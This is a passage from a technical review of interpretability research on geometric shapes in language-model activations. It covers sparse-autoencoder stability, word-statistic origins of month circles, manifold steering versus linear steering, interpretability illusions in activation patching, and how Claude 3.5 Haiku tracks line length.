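add up to $2\cos\theta\;v$, so a weight of $1/(2\cos\theta)$ on each gives exactly $v$. This works for any $e$ and any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees. A TopK SAE has no reason to prefer one choice to another, since it limits the number of active features and ignores the size of their weights. Delisle and Tan found 38 to 106 features per model that partly aligned with PC1 in this way, and almost none of them recurred when they trained the SAE again from a different random start.

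They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In five models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random. In GPT-2, adding a penalty on the size of the weights raised the share of top features that recurred from 6% to 95%. The total weight in the example is $1/\cos\theta$, so the penalty is smallest at $\theta=0$.

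Delisle and Tan tested individual features, but their results suggest how a false shape could arise. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bhalla and colleagues searched, 62 of these features fired almost only at the first position of a text. Features that fire together so reliably would probably be strongly coupled, so a search could easily return them as a group. Much of the group's variation would lie in one direction, so the group could also pass a test for low dimension. But it would represent only the start of a text, and its other directions would change from one training run to the next.

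Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of reconstruction. If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside PC1}\approx\frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w_1}.$$

An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Such an SAE could miss or badly distort a shape despite its high score.

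Delisle and Tan remove PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. For an existing SAE, they exclude every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01. Excluding the first position also works in some models. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen. A discovered shape should still be present after these corrections. The same applies to image models, since PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance in DINOv2, an earlier relative of the model on which Fel and colleagues tested their block-sparse featurizers.

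### Networks with random weights

SAEs can find interpretable features even in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues at the University of Bristol trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the feature fired on marked tokens.

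In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while smaller models had a wider gap. In a control that gave a token a new random embedding every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. The overlap probably occurs because text already has a sparse structure, since most words are rare, and a random network preserves much of it. However, features from random networks mostly fired on one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

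So a good automatic label is not evidence that the network learned the feature, and the same could be true of a tidy shape. Heap and colleagues didn't look for shapes, but their random copies would be a good baseline for doing so. How to interpret a shape in a copy depends on which weights are random. If the copy keeps the trained embeddings, a circle of months in a later layer may have passed through from them. If the embeddings are random too, "January" and "February" start out unrelated, and any remaining shape must come from the prompts or the architecture.

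The years template could produce such a shape. Llama splits numbers so that years in the same decade share their first token and years ten apart share their last token. Attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, even with random weights. Some of the decade and last-digit structure in the activations might therefore appear without training, although the correct order of the decades should not.

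### Shapes inherited from word statistics

A shape can pass all of these checks and still be a by-product of the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle of months from how often words occur near each other. Their theory concerns word embedding models, which give each word a vector and are much simpler than language models. The dot product of the vectors for words $j$ and $k$ approximates their pointwise mutual information (PMI), $M_{jk}$, which here compares how often the two words appear close together with how often they would by chance.

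"January" appears near "February" more often than near "August". Suppose that for months, $M_{jk}$ depends only on how far apart they are around the year, so $M_{jk}=c(j-k)$ with $c(r)=c(-r)$. Each row of the matrix is then the row above it shifted by one place. Multiplying such a matrix by a wave that fits a whole number of times into the year returns the same wave, rescaled:

$$\sum_{k} c(j-k)\cos\frac{2\pi mk}{12}=\lambda_m\cos\frac{2\pi mj}{12},\qquad \lambda_m=\sum_r c(r)\cos\frac{2\pi mr}{12}.$$

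The sine wave has the same $\lambda_m$. Waves that a matrix only rescales are its eigenvectors, and they determine the principal components of the embeddings. For $m$ from 1 to 5, the components therefore come in pairs that place month $j$ at

$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_m}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi mj}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi mj}{12}\right).$$

With $m=1$, this is a circle with the months in order, and with $m=2$ the months go round twice. If the association halves with each month of distance, $\lambda_1$ is about 1.98 and $\lambda_2$ about 0.98. The circle accounts for 44% of the variance between months and the second loop for 22%, so a two-dimensional plot shows the circle, and the later loops appear as ripples.

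Years don't wrap around, so the same argument predicts an open curve for them, with waves of increasing frequency. This curve is closely related to the horseshoe, the shape that a gradual loss of similarity produces in PCA. Karkada and colleagues found that embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations inside large language models both matched their predictions well.

They also removed all co-occurrences between months from the Wikipedia statistics, and the circle remained because thousands of other words are seasonal. "Ski" still links December to January, and "beach" links July to August. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects a pattern spread over the whole vocabulary, so the circle is a robust prediction of the theory. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry, including one among musical chords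 that leads to the circle of fifths.

A language model can also use context, so word statistics don't explain everything in it. In the word embeddings, "May" fits poorly on the circle of months because it is also a verb. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is the month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't yet explain.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues at Imperial College London, 2026) shows that a network can arrange the months in a circle even when its task doesn't require moving around that circle. The researchers trained a small autoencoder to compress and then reconstruct lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. This task involves no calendar arithmetic, but the months still formed a circle, with "Christmas" close to "December". Placing related words in similar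 directions saves space, because the presence of "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

The circle depended on how much the network had to compress. In a simplified version with 12 features whose correlations formed a ring, the circle appeared when the autoencoder had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, the features formed opposite pairs, and with 12, each feature had its own perpendicular direction. Such a circle is real and would recur across training runs and in natural text, but the network only has to recover from it which months are present.

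Prieto and colleagues contrast this with shapes that a network needs for a calculation. They trained one network to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, and another to give the compass direction from one US city to another. The training data had no correlations between particular numbers or cities, so statistics like those of word use couldn't produce a shape. The networks still learned circles and a map. Accuracy was 94% on addition and 93% on the city task when the researchers kept only the few directions that encode angles or coordinates, and fell to 3% and 22% when they removed those directions.

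One suggested test is whether a shape reflects words that tend to occur together. If it does, those statistics can explain the shape without any calculation by the network, though the network may still use it. Mistral 7B probably inherited its weekday circle from text, yet Engels and colleagues could change the model's answers to weekday problems by editing the position on that circle. GPT-2 also has a clear circle but failed most of the problems. Finding out whether a model uses a shape therefore requires an intervention, wherever the shape came from.

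### Agreement between SAEs

Bhalla and colleagues compared SAEs of different designs using optimal transport, which finds the closest overall match between two sets of features. Only the features' responses to known shapes matched well. Their responses to random text matched only slightly better than their directions did.

This makes sense if the SAEs divide the same shape differently. One SAE might cover a circle with 12 features and another with 24, so few features would have an exact counterpart, but both sets of weights would change with the angle. Dooms and colleagues' bilinear autoencoders showed a similar pattern, with unstable features inside a stable overall space. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2026 paper by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the subspaces spanned by features mostly recur across training runs even where individual features don't. Massive activations don't explain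 most of the instability, since removing PC1 stabilised the most important features but left the share of all features that recur at 44–68%.

The agreement on known shapes is encouraging but less impressive than it sounds. Bhalla and colleagues show it in a figure without giving numbers. Any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve the distances between them, and all these SAEs learned from the same layer of the same model, so they could agree on a shape even if a template created it. Agreement would be more convincing if a search found the same shapes separately in each SAE, without labelled examples.

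### A protocol for candidate shapes

A study that searches for shapes could combine these checks as follows.

1. **Choose the score in advance.** For a suspected ring, one option is the standard deviation of the points' distance from the centre, divided by the mean distance. This is 0 for a perfect circle and about 0.52 for a round Gaussian cloud. If the concept has known values, the score can be how well position on the shape predicts them.

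2. **Hold out data.** Split the texts by document and by template, since neighbouring tokens are not independent. Group the features, fit the shape and write its label on one part, then compute the score on the other.

3. **Run the search on baselines.** Scrambled firings test the grouping. Gaussian data with the same covariance as the group's activations test the shape, because they have the same principal components but no ring. For open curves, use random paths. For a network with random weights, retrain the SAE as well. If $b$ of $B$ baseline scores are at least as good as the real one, the p-value is
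$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

4. **Repeat with other seeds.** Train at least five SAEs from different random starts, with PC1 removed, and look for the shape in each. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the $k$-dimensional spaces found in two runs, their overlap is
$$\frac1k\,\|U^\top V\|_F^2,$$
the sum of the squared entries of $U^\top V$ divided by $k$. It is 1 for identical spaces and averages $k/d$ for random ones, or 0.0007 for three dimensions out of 4,096.

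5. **Correct for the number of candidates.** With 1,000 groups and the usual threshold of $p<0.05$, about 50 meaningless groups would pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)}\le iq/m$, and accepts the first $i$ candidates. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries below about $q$. With $m=1{,}000$ and $q=0.1$, accepting exactly three shapes requires the third-smallest p-value to be at most 0.0003, which takes at least 3,333 baseline scores. A scrambled run with 1,000 groups of similar sizes supplies about 1,000 scores, so four runs may be enough. The count $m$ should include every group, layer and SAE that the researchers tried, including those that never reached a figure.

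## Testing by intervention whether the network uses a shape

To test whether a network uses a shape, researchers change an activation during a forward pass and measure the effect on the output. Three results together would be good evidence that the network uses the shape. First, moving the activation along the shape should change the output as predicted. For example, as the activation moves from Monday to Thursday, the model should answer Tuesday and then Wednesday. Second, other behaviour should stay the same. Third, moving along the shape should work better than taking a path between the same end points that ignores it. Otherwise, only the end points may matter.

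Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues at Goodfire and several universities made the most direct comparison of this kind in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026). They conclude that the geometry of activations is "not merely incidental" to behaviour.

### Fitting one curve to activations and another to outputs

Their main model was Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it 49 addition questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", pairing each of the seven days with each increment from one to seven. They wrote similar questions about months (84 questions), letters (48) and people's ages (909). For each question, they recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32, just before the model answers.

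They then averaged the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, so "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the average for Wednesday. They kept the 64 directions in which the activations vary most and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, exactly through the averages. For weekdays and months, they closed the curve into a loop and used each average's angle in the first two principal components as its position along the curve. For letters and ages, they used the known order.

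They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For weekdays, an output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words combined. They measured how much two outputs $p$ and $q$ differ with the Hellinger distance,

$$d_H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. The average outputs for the seven days also form a ring, because the model gives most of its leftover probability to the days next to the right answer.

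Let $s(u)$ be the point at position $u$ on the activation curve, and let $h_0=s(u_0)$ and $h_1=s(u_1)$ be the averages for two answers. As $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the two ways of steering from one to the other are

$$\pi_{\text{linear}}(t)=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{manifold}}(t)=s\big((1-t)\,u_0+t\,u_1\big).$$

Linear steering mixes the activations, while manifold steering mixes their positions and looks up the matching point on the curve. Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 points along each path, inserted each into the same 16 randomly chosen questions, and averaged the outputs.

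### Results on four kinds of question

Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday moved the probability steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Linear steering made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of some paths, unrelated words became more likely than any of the valid answers.

To put a number on this, they measured how far the steered outputs were from the output curve, which stands for the model's natural behaviour. If $p(t)$ is the output at point $t$ and $q$ can be any point on the output curve, the total deviation is

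$$E=\sum_{t=1}^{50}\ \min_{q}\Big(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Big).$$

The inner sum is the overlap between two outputs, which is 1 if the outputs are identical. They also checked whether pairs of points that are far apart along the activation curve are far apart along the output curve too.

| Questions about | Correlation with output distance: along the curve | Correlation with output distance: straight line | Deviation: manifold steering | Deviation: linear steering |
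|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Manifold steering reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8 on average, and the difference was statistically significant for all four kinds of question. The absolute improvement varies more across the four kinds. Averaged over 50 points, the weekday scores correspond to an overlap with natural outputs of about 0.99 for manifold steering and 0.98 for linear steering. For ages, the overlaps are about 0.90 and 0.76, so the choice of path matters much more there.

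### Would a model without a circle do the same?

These results fit the idea that the model uses the circle, but a model with no circle could produce much the same pattern. Suppose that the log-probabilities depend linearly on the activation, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Linear steering then gives answer $j$ the probability

$$p_j(t)\ \propto\ p_j(0)^{1-t}\,p_j(1)^{t}.$$

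Now suppose that the seven days are unrelated. Whenever the model answers with one day, it gives that day a probability of 0.94 and each of the other six 0.01, without favouring neighbours. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the formula gives Monday and Thursday about 40% each and every other day about 4%. This is teleportation, although the model has no circle. (Words that are fairly plausible at both ends also gain in the middle, which might explain the unrelated words.)

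A curve through the seven averages in calendar order would still produce Tuesday and then Wednesday in this model, because it passes through the average activations for those answers. It would also have the lower deviation, because the output curve passes through the same answers. So the comparison mainly shows that passing through the intermediate answers works better than skipping them.

The distance correlations have a similar problem. Suppose the activations for 24 letters all lie at right angles to one another, at the same distance from the origin. Every letter is then equally far from every other. The same is true of the outputs if the model is certain of every answer. If we join the letters in alphabetical order with straight segments in each space, the path from C to F is three segments long and the path from C to Z is 23. The two sets of path lengths would correlate perfectly, although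 neither space places neighbouring letters closer together than other letters. The correlations of 0.999 for letters and ages are therefore weak evidence, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order. The weekday and month results are more informative, since the order around each ring came from the activations.

*Single Token Geometry 04*, a blog post that argues for a rival theory, objects that Goodfire gives no mathematical reason why the two sets of distances should match. The example suggests that much of the match needs no deep explanation. The post also objects that the fitted curves are only traces of the network's computation and may not produce it. This concern is reasonable, but the post has no experiments to support its alternative.

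Other paths would make a better comparison than the straight line that Wurgaft and colleagues used, because they could test two things it doesn't. One could join the same averages with straight segments to see whether the curvature between them matters. One could also fit the curve to the even ages only, and check whether the points halfway between them make the model answer with the odd ages.

Their own theory doesn't settle the route between neighbouring answers either. They describe manifold steering as taking the shortest path when it is expensive to move through regions with few natural activations. If $\rho(h)$ is the density of natural activations at $h$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, the length of a path is

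$$L=\int_0^1\frac{\|\dot\pi(t)\|}{\sqrt{\alpha\,\rho(\pi(t))+\beta}}\,dt.$$

For weekdays, Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes the activations as seven clusters arranged in a circle. In the empty space between two clusters, $\rho$ is close to zero and every route is penalized about equally per unit of length, so the best route is a straight line. The theory therefore gives a reason for a path to pass through the Tuesday and Wednesday clusters, but not to curve between them.

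Linear steering also overwrote the whole activation, whereas manifold steering changed only the 64 chosen components and left the rest of the question's activation unchanged. This could put linear steering at a disadvantage, because it discards more information about the question. It shouldn't matter for weekdays or letters, since the activations for 49 questions can differ in at most 48 directions, and the 64 components can hold all of them. For months and ages, it might account for some of the difference between the two methods' results.

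The choice of layer limits what these comparisons can show. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 so that the model would have finished forming its representation of the answer. Steering there tests how the last few layers turn that representation into a word, but not whether the model used a circle to do the addition. Engels and colleagues' edits to Mistral 7B are better evidence on that point, because they changed the starting day in early layers and the model then computed a new answer.

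### Working back from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 target outputs along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search did not use the activation curve. It started from the straight line between two averages and could move ten control points in 32 of the 64 directions.

They then measured how close the resulting points $x_t$ came to the manifold-steering path:

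$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_t \text{distance}(x_t,\text{path})^2}{\sum_t\|x_t-\bar x\|^2}.$$

A value of 1 means all the points lie on that path. The result was 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. It was 0.75 compared with 0.32 for months, 0.78 compared with 0.23 for letters, and 0.47 compared with 0.24 for ages. So the outputs alone recover a good part of the curve for weekdays, months and letters, but less than half of it for ages.

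Some of this recovery follows from the setup. The target outputs already list Tuesday and Wednesday in order, so the search has to find activations that produce them. The score also leaves out any direction in which the manifold-steering path barely extends, so it can miss large detours. But eight probabilities can't determine 32 coordinates, so many different activations could give the same output, and the search didn't have to find ones near the curve.

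In three of the four tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty on unusually long or short activations to keep the search away from a "high-norm shortcut". This suggests that the search tended to leave the curve without the penalty, and that activations far from the curve could also produce the desired outputs. The weekday search had no such penalty and still reached 0.77.

### A grid of words and a car on a hill

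The circle of weekdays might come from word statistics in the training text, as Karkada and colleagues argue. To study a shape that can't come from that text, Wurgaft and colleagues had a model learn an arrangement of words from its prompt. They placed 25 unrelated nouns, such as "film" and "rain", on a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama 3.1 8B a 2,048-word random walk, in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. After enough of the walk, the model's activations for the words formed a curved sheet that reflected the grid.

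They fitted a smooth surface through the average activations, using the known grid coordinates. Distances along the surface correlated at 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. Moving vertically on the surface changed the model's apparent position in the column with little effect on its position in the row, and moving horizontally did the reverse. Linear steering again made the output jump between distant words. Results were similar for a 9 × 9 arrangement that closes into a cylinder.

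This shows that a model can form a new two-dimensional shape while reading a prompt, and that editing that shape changes the output. The evidence that the two directions are independent is less conclusive. A vertical path passes through the averages for the words in one column, so steering that reproduces those words would stay in the column even if the directions were not independent.

They also trained a small network on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to escape a valley. An encoder turns each video frame into 64 numbers, and the rest of the network uses them to predict the next frame. The activations for the car's positions lie on a curve that almost closes, because the activations at the left wall and at the goal are similar. Straight-line distance between activations is therefore a poor guide to how far apart two positions are. It had a correlation of only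 0.06 with distance along the output curve, while distance along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99.

But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated this output curve from the network's activations, not its predictions. They based the probability of each position on the distance between an activation and the average activation for that position. The "behaviour" is therefore another description of the same activations, so the two curves should be expected to agree closely. The predicted video frames are better evidence because they are the only real outputs in this experiment, though they come from one example path. Manifold steering moved the car smoothly up the hill, while linear steering produced a blurred or ambiguous car that then jumped to the end.

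### Changing an average without changing the spread

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of whether steering leaves other behaviour unchanged. It also comes from Goodfire and shares several authors with the manifold steering paper. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. The model has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities directly show the distribution it predicts. After about 100 numbers, the mean and standard deviation of that distribution were fairly close to the true values.

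Sarfati and colleagues collected activations for means from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and for standard deviations from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. Each set formed a smooth curve, and the two curves were perpendicular. They then tried to move the model's estimate of the mean from 300 to 500 without changing its estimate of the standard deviation.

Linear steering added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This moved the mean of the output distribution as intended but made the distribution much broader. When steering followed a curve through the averages instead, the standard deviation stayed close to 100.

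As with the weekdays, the curve passes through averages that already have the right output. But here the failure of linear steering is more informative, because a simple linear model would not have failed. If log-probabilities depend linearly on the activation, the halfway point between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{(x-300)^2+(x-700)^2}{4\sigma^2}\Big)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

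This is a normal distribution with mean 500 and an unchanged spread. The real output was much broader, so either the model's predictions are not close enough to normal distributions or they don't depend linearly on the activation. In both cases, the route between the end points matters.

Broad outputs can also occur without steering. In another experiment, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 in the middle of a list. The model's estimate of the mean soon followed, but its estimate of the spread rose sharply and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Linear steering may therefore put the model into a state like the one it enters when the evidence has just changed, but it still fails if the goal is to change only the mean.

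They also steered with linear probes, using a separate probe for each value of the mean and interpolating between them. This kept the spread steady only for means between about 300 and 500. In their main steering experiments, they changed the mean while holding the spread fixed, but didn't try the reverse. They also found that adding the two curves doesn't reproduce the activations for every combination of mean and spread, so controlling the two separately would require a map of the whole surface.

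An independent reproduction with the same model found the same contrast between linear and manifold steering, but its results did not match the reported accuracy of interpolation between probes, even with the original code.

Wurgaft and colleagues found a related surface for weekdays in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The model became less certain as they asked it to add more days, up to 20. The average activations for additions of 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days formed rings stacked roughly into a cylinder. Moving around each of the first three rings kept the days in order, and the answers were less certain on each successive ring. They suggest that researchers could adjust a model's confidence this way.

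### Right answers by the wrong route

An edited activation can also produce the predicted answer through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrated this for subspace patching, which copies part of the activation from one input into another. If the inputs have activations $a$ and $b$ and the part to be copied lies along a direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

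$$b'=b+(v\cdot a-v\cdot b)\,v.$$

Their example is a tiny network that outputs the number it receives. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $(h_1,h_2,h_3)=(x,0,x)$, and then calculates $2h_2+h_3=x$. The calculation doesn't use $h_1$, and $h_2$ is zero for every input, so $h_3$ alone determines the output. If the input is 1 and we patch in the activation for 5 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$.

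The patch works perfectly, as if $h_1$ and $h_2$ together stored the input, but it leaves $h_3$ unchanged. It switches on $h_2$, which is normally inactive, using the information in $h_1$, which normally has no effect.

They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. In one, Mary and John visit a shop and John hands over some milk, so the sentence should end with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it has the desired effect on the output. In one layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. But replacing the MLP's entire hidden activation didn't reduce it at all. The MLP has 3,072 hidden values and only 768 outputs,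 so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. When they removed the part of the trained direction that lay in those dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

By contrast, a direction trained on the residual stream reduced the preference by 140.7%, so the model usually came to prefer the wrong name. After the same kind of correction, the reduction was still 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion. This is somewhat reassuring for manifold steering, which also edits the residual stream.

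In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that information often lies partly in directions that later parts of the network ignore, so a sound explanation can fail a test that removes those directions. When they apply this test to $h_3$ in the tiny network, only 20% of the effect remains.

This calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, both $h_3$ and the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ keep their full effect. The test can't reliably distinguish these directions in this network, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt it there, though not quite for the reason they give.

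They also point out that the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, and interpret this as a failure to find anything. They often get much higher rates in their own work, such as about 85% in one study. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to this answer, so one part can matter without changing the answer by itself. The disagreement is partly about how large an effect has to be before it needs an explanation.

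Both sides would probably agree that edits should stay close to the activations that real inputs produce. Wu and colleagues call these the "data-induced submanifold", and two of them, Atticus Geiger and Noah Goodman, later worked on manifold steering. A path fitted to natural activations is less likely to switch on something that real inputs never activate.

But the fitted curve can also pass through regions where natural activations don't occur. An average of points on a curved surface may lie off the surface, and the arcs between weekdays cross gaps between clusters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses the term "hidden pathway" for any unit, direction or circuit that is inactive under natural activations in a given context but that an intervention can switch on. Moving an activation into one of those gaps may switch on some hidden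 pathways.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained language models to measure how often interventions use such pathways. The planted pathways had no effect on any benchmark prompt. On a gender task, when the pathways were visible in individual units, 81–100% of the successes of distributed alignment search depended mainly on them. The search still succeeded when Liu and Chen kept it away from the directions the model uses.

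This is a serious warning about any edit that researchers optimise for its effect on the output. The warning applies to the paths that Wurgaft and colleagues derived from target outputs, although they limited the search to directions in which natural activations vary. It applies less to paths along the fitted curve, which they did not optimise for their effect on the output. Liu and Chen could detect many of the false successes from unusual activity in individual units, and a similar check would strengthen the evidence for manifold steering.

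### Shapes found without labels

All the fitted curves and surfaces in these experiments depend on labels. Wurgaft and colleagues needed the correct answers to calculate the averages, even for weekdays and months, whose order they then read from the activations. They leave fitting without labels to future work. Bhalla and colleagues found their shape for scientific uncertainty without labels but do not report steering along it.

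Two results come closer. Engels and colleagues edited weekdays in a plane found by an unsupervised search, but they tested positions in the plane and not a path along a fitted curve. Fel and colleagues steered images of pretzels within a block learned without labels, but they didn't measure whether this worked better than a simpler edit.

A full test on a newly discovered shape would be harder than the weekday test, where the possible answers are known and each is a single word. Moving an activation along the shape for scientific uncertainty might produce a cautious verb, a wider error bar or an extra sentence about limitations. Researchers would have to decide in advance which of these changes to look for, and compare whole passages of text instead of the probabilities of a few words. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the same difficulty with concepts such as refusal and sycophancy, where they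 don't yet know whether curves are the right kind of object to look for.

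## Tracing the computations that run on shapes

Steering along a shape can show that position on it affects the output, but not how the network calculates with that position. To find that out, researchers have to identify which parts of the network read the shape, what those parts compute from it, and where they write the result. The most detailed studies of this kind cover how networks determine when to start a new line of text and how they add numbers.

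### Counting the characters in a line

Many emails, court rulings and source files break their lines at a fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026, first published in October 2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, predicts these line breaks. The model has to compare the length of the current line with that of earlier lines, then check whether the next word still fits. But tokens vary in length, and the input doesn't include their character counts.

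In the main example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has used 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters including the space and the full stop, so the model should start a new line.

Gurnee and colleagues started from a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. They used these features to calculate an attribution graph, which shows how features raise or lower one another's activations on a single prompt. In the graph, features for the current position and for the width of the previous line activate features for the distance to the limit. The distance features combine with features for the expected next word to predict the line break.

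They then rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for features that track the character count. They found ten, each active over a limited range of counts, with wider ranges at higher counts. They also averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95% of their variance. A linear readout after layer 1 also predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so researchers who tested only for a linear code could easily have missed the curve.

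PCA turns most ordered data into smooth curves, so this picture is weak evidence by itself. The interventions are more convincing. Replacing the average for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the researchers edited only the six dimensions. Removing these dimensions greatly changed the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break.

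### Comparing two curves

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head multiplies the activations of both tokens by learned matrices and takes the dot product:

$$\text{score}=(W_Q x)\cdot(W_K y).$$

Here $x$ is the activation of the current token and $y$ is the activation of an earlier token. The head takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores. In this task, $x$ contains the character count so far, $i$, and $y$, at the previous line break, contains the line width, $k$.

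Suppose, for simplicity, that both numbers lie on circles and that each character corresponds to a turn by a small angle $\omega$. If the matrices turn the count forward by $\varepsilon$ extra characters, the score is proportional to

$$\cos\big(\omega(k-i-\varepsilon)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\varepsilon=8$, the head responds most strongly at 42 characters in a 50-character line, or at 72 in an 80-character line. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the score would depend on the product $ik$, which has no peak at any particular distance from the end.

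Gurnee and colleagues found several "boundary heads" that work much like this. In the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a count's direction and a width's direction was at most about 0.25. After they applied one boundary head's matrices, the highest similarity was close to 1, and each count matched a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The evidence here comes from the network's weights as well as from edits to its activations.

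A single boundary head leaves some distances ambiguous because its score falls off on both sides of the peak. One head, for example, gave similar outputs with 5 characters left and with 17. The model therefore uses about three such heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Their outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions on which the distances are evenly spaced. After finding the first head, the researchers correctly predicted that others existed.

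Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining, $r$, and the length of the next word, $w$, vary along almost perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary can then separate the cases where the word fits, $r\ge w$, from those where it doesn't. On real text, this boundary had an AUC of 0.91, which means that given one token just before a line break and one that isn't, it ranks them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from the model's wrong guesses about the next word.

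### What the curves simplified

Gurnee and colleagues also traced how the model produces the count. Each of five heads in the first layer attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Together they estimate the count as roughly four characters per token, with a correction for long and short tokens. Each head's output lies close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. These five heads predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and using 11 heads across two layers raises this to 0.97.

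This account led the researchers to expect a certain kind of mistake from the model. Some of the heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt, it drew the heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the strings that distracted the heads more tended to disrupt the prediction more.

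The curves make the comparison of count and width much simpler to describe. A feature-based account has to list how strongly each count feature interacts with each width feature in each head, whereas the geometric account needs one rotation per head. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra detail a "complexity tax". But the geometric account describes the same operation and is no more accurate. It also covers only the steps that involve numbers. For operations on meaning, such as choosing the next word, Gurnee and colleagues relied entirely on features.

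The researchers needed software to find the features and calculate the graph. When they first tried to work without these, they trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. Dozens of the features then seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and they could tell them apart only after testing them on text with known counts. A person also had to recognise that the variable was the character count before anyone could fit the curve. The researchers describe the result as an existence proof more than a general recipe. They don't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, handles words made of several tokens, or deals with its uncertainty about the count.

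### Adding numbers by rotation

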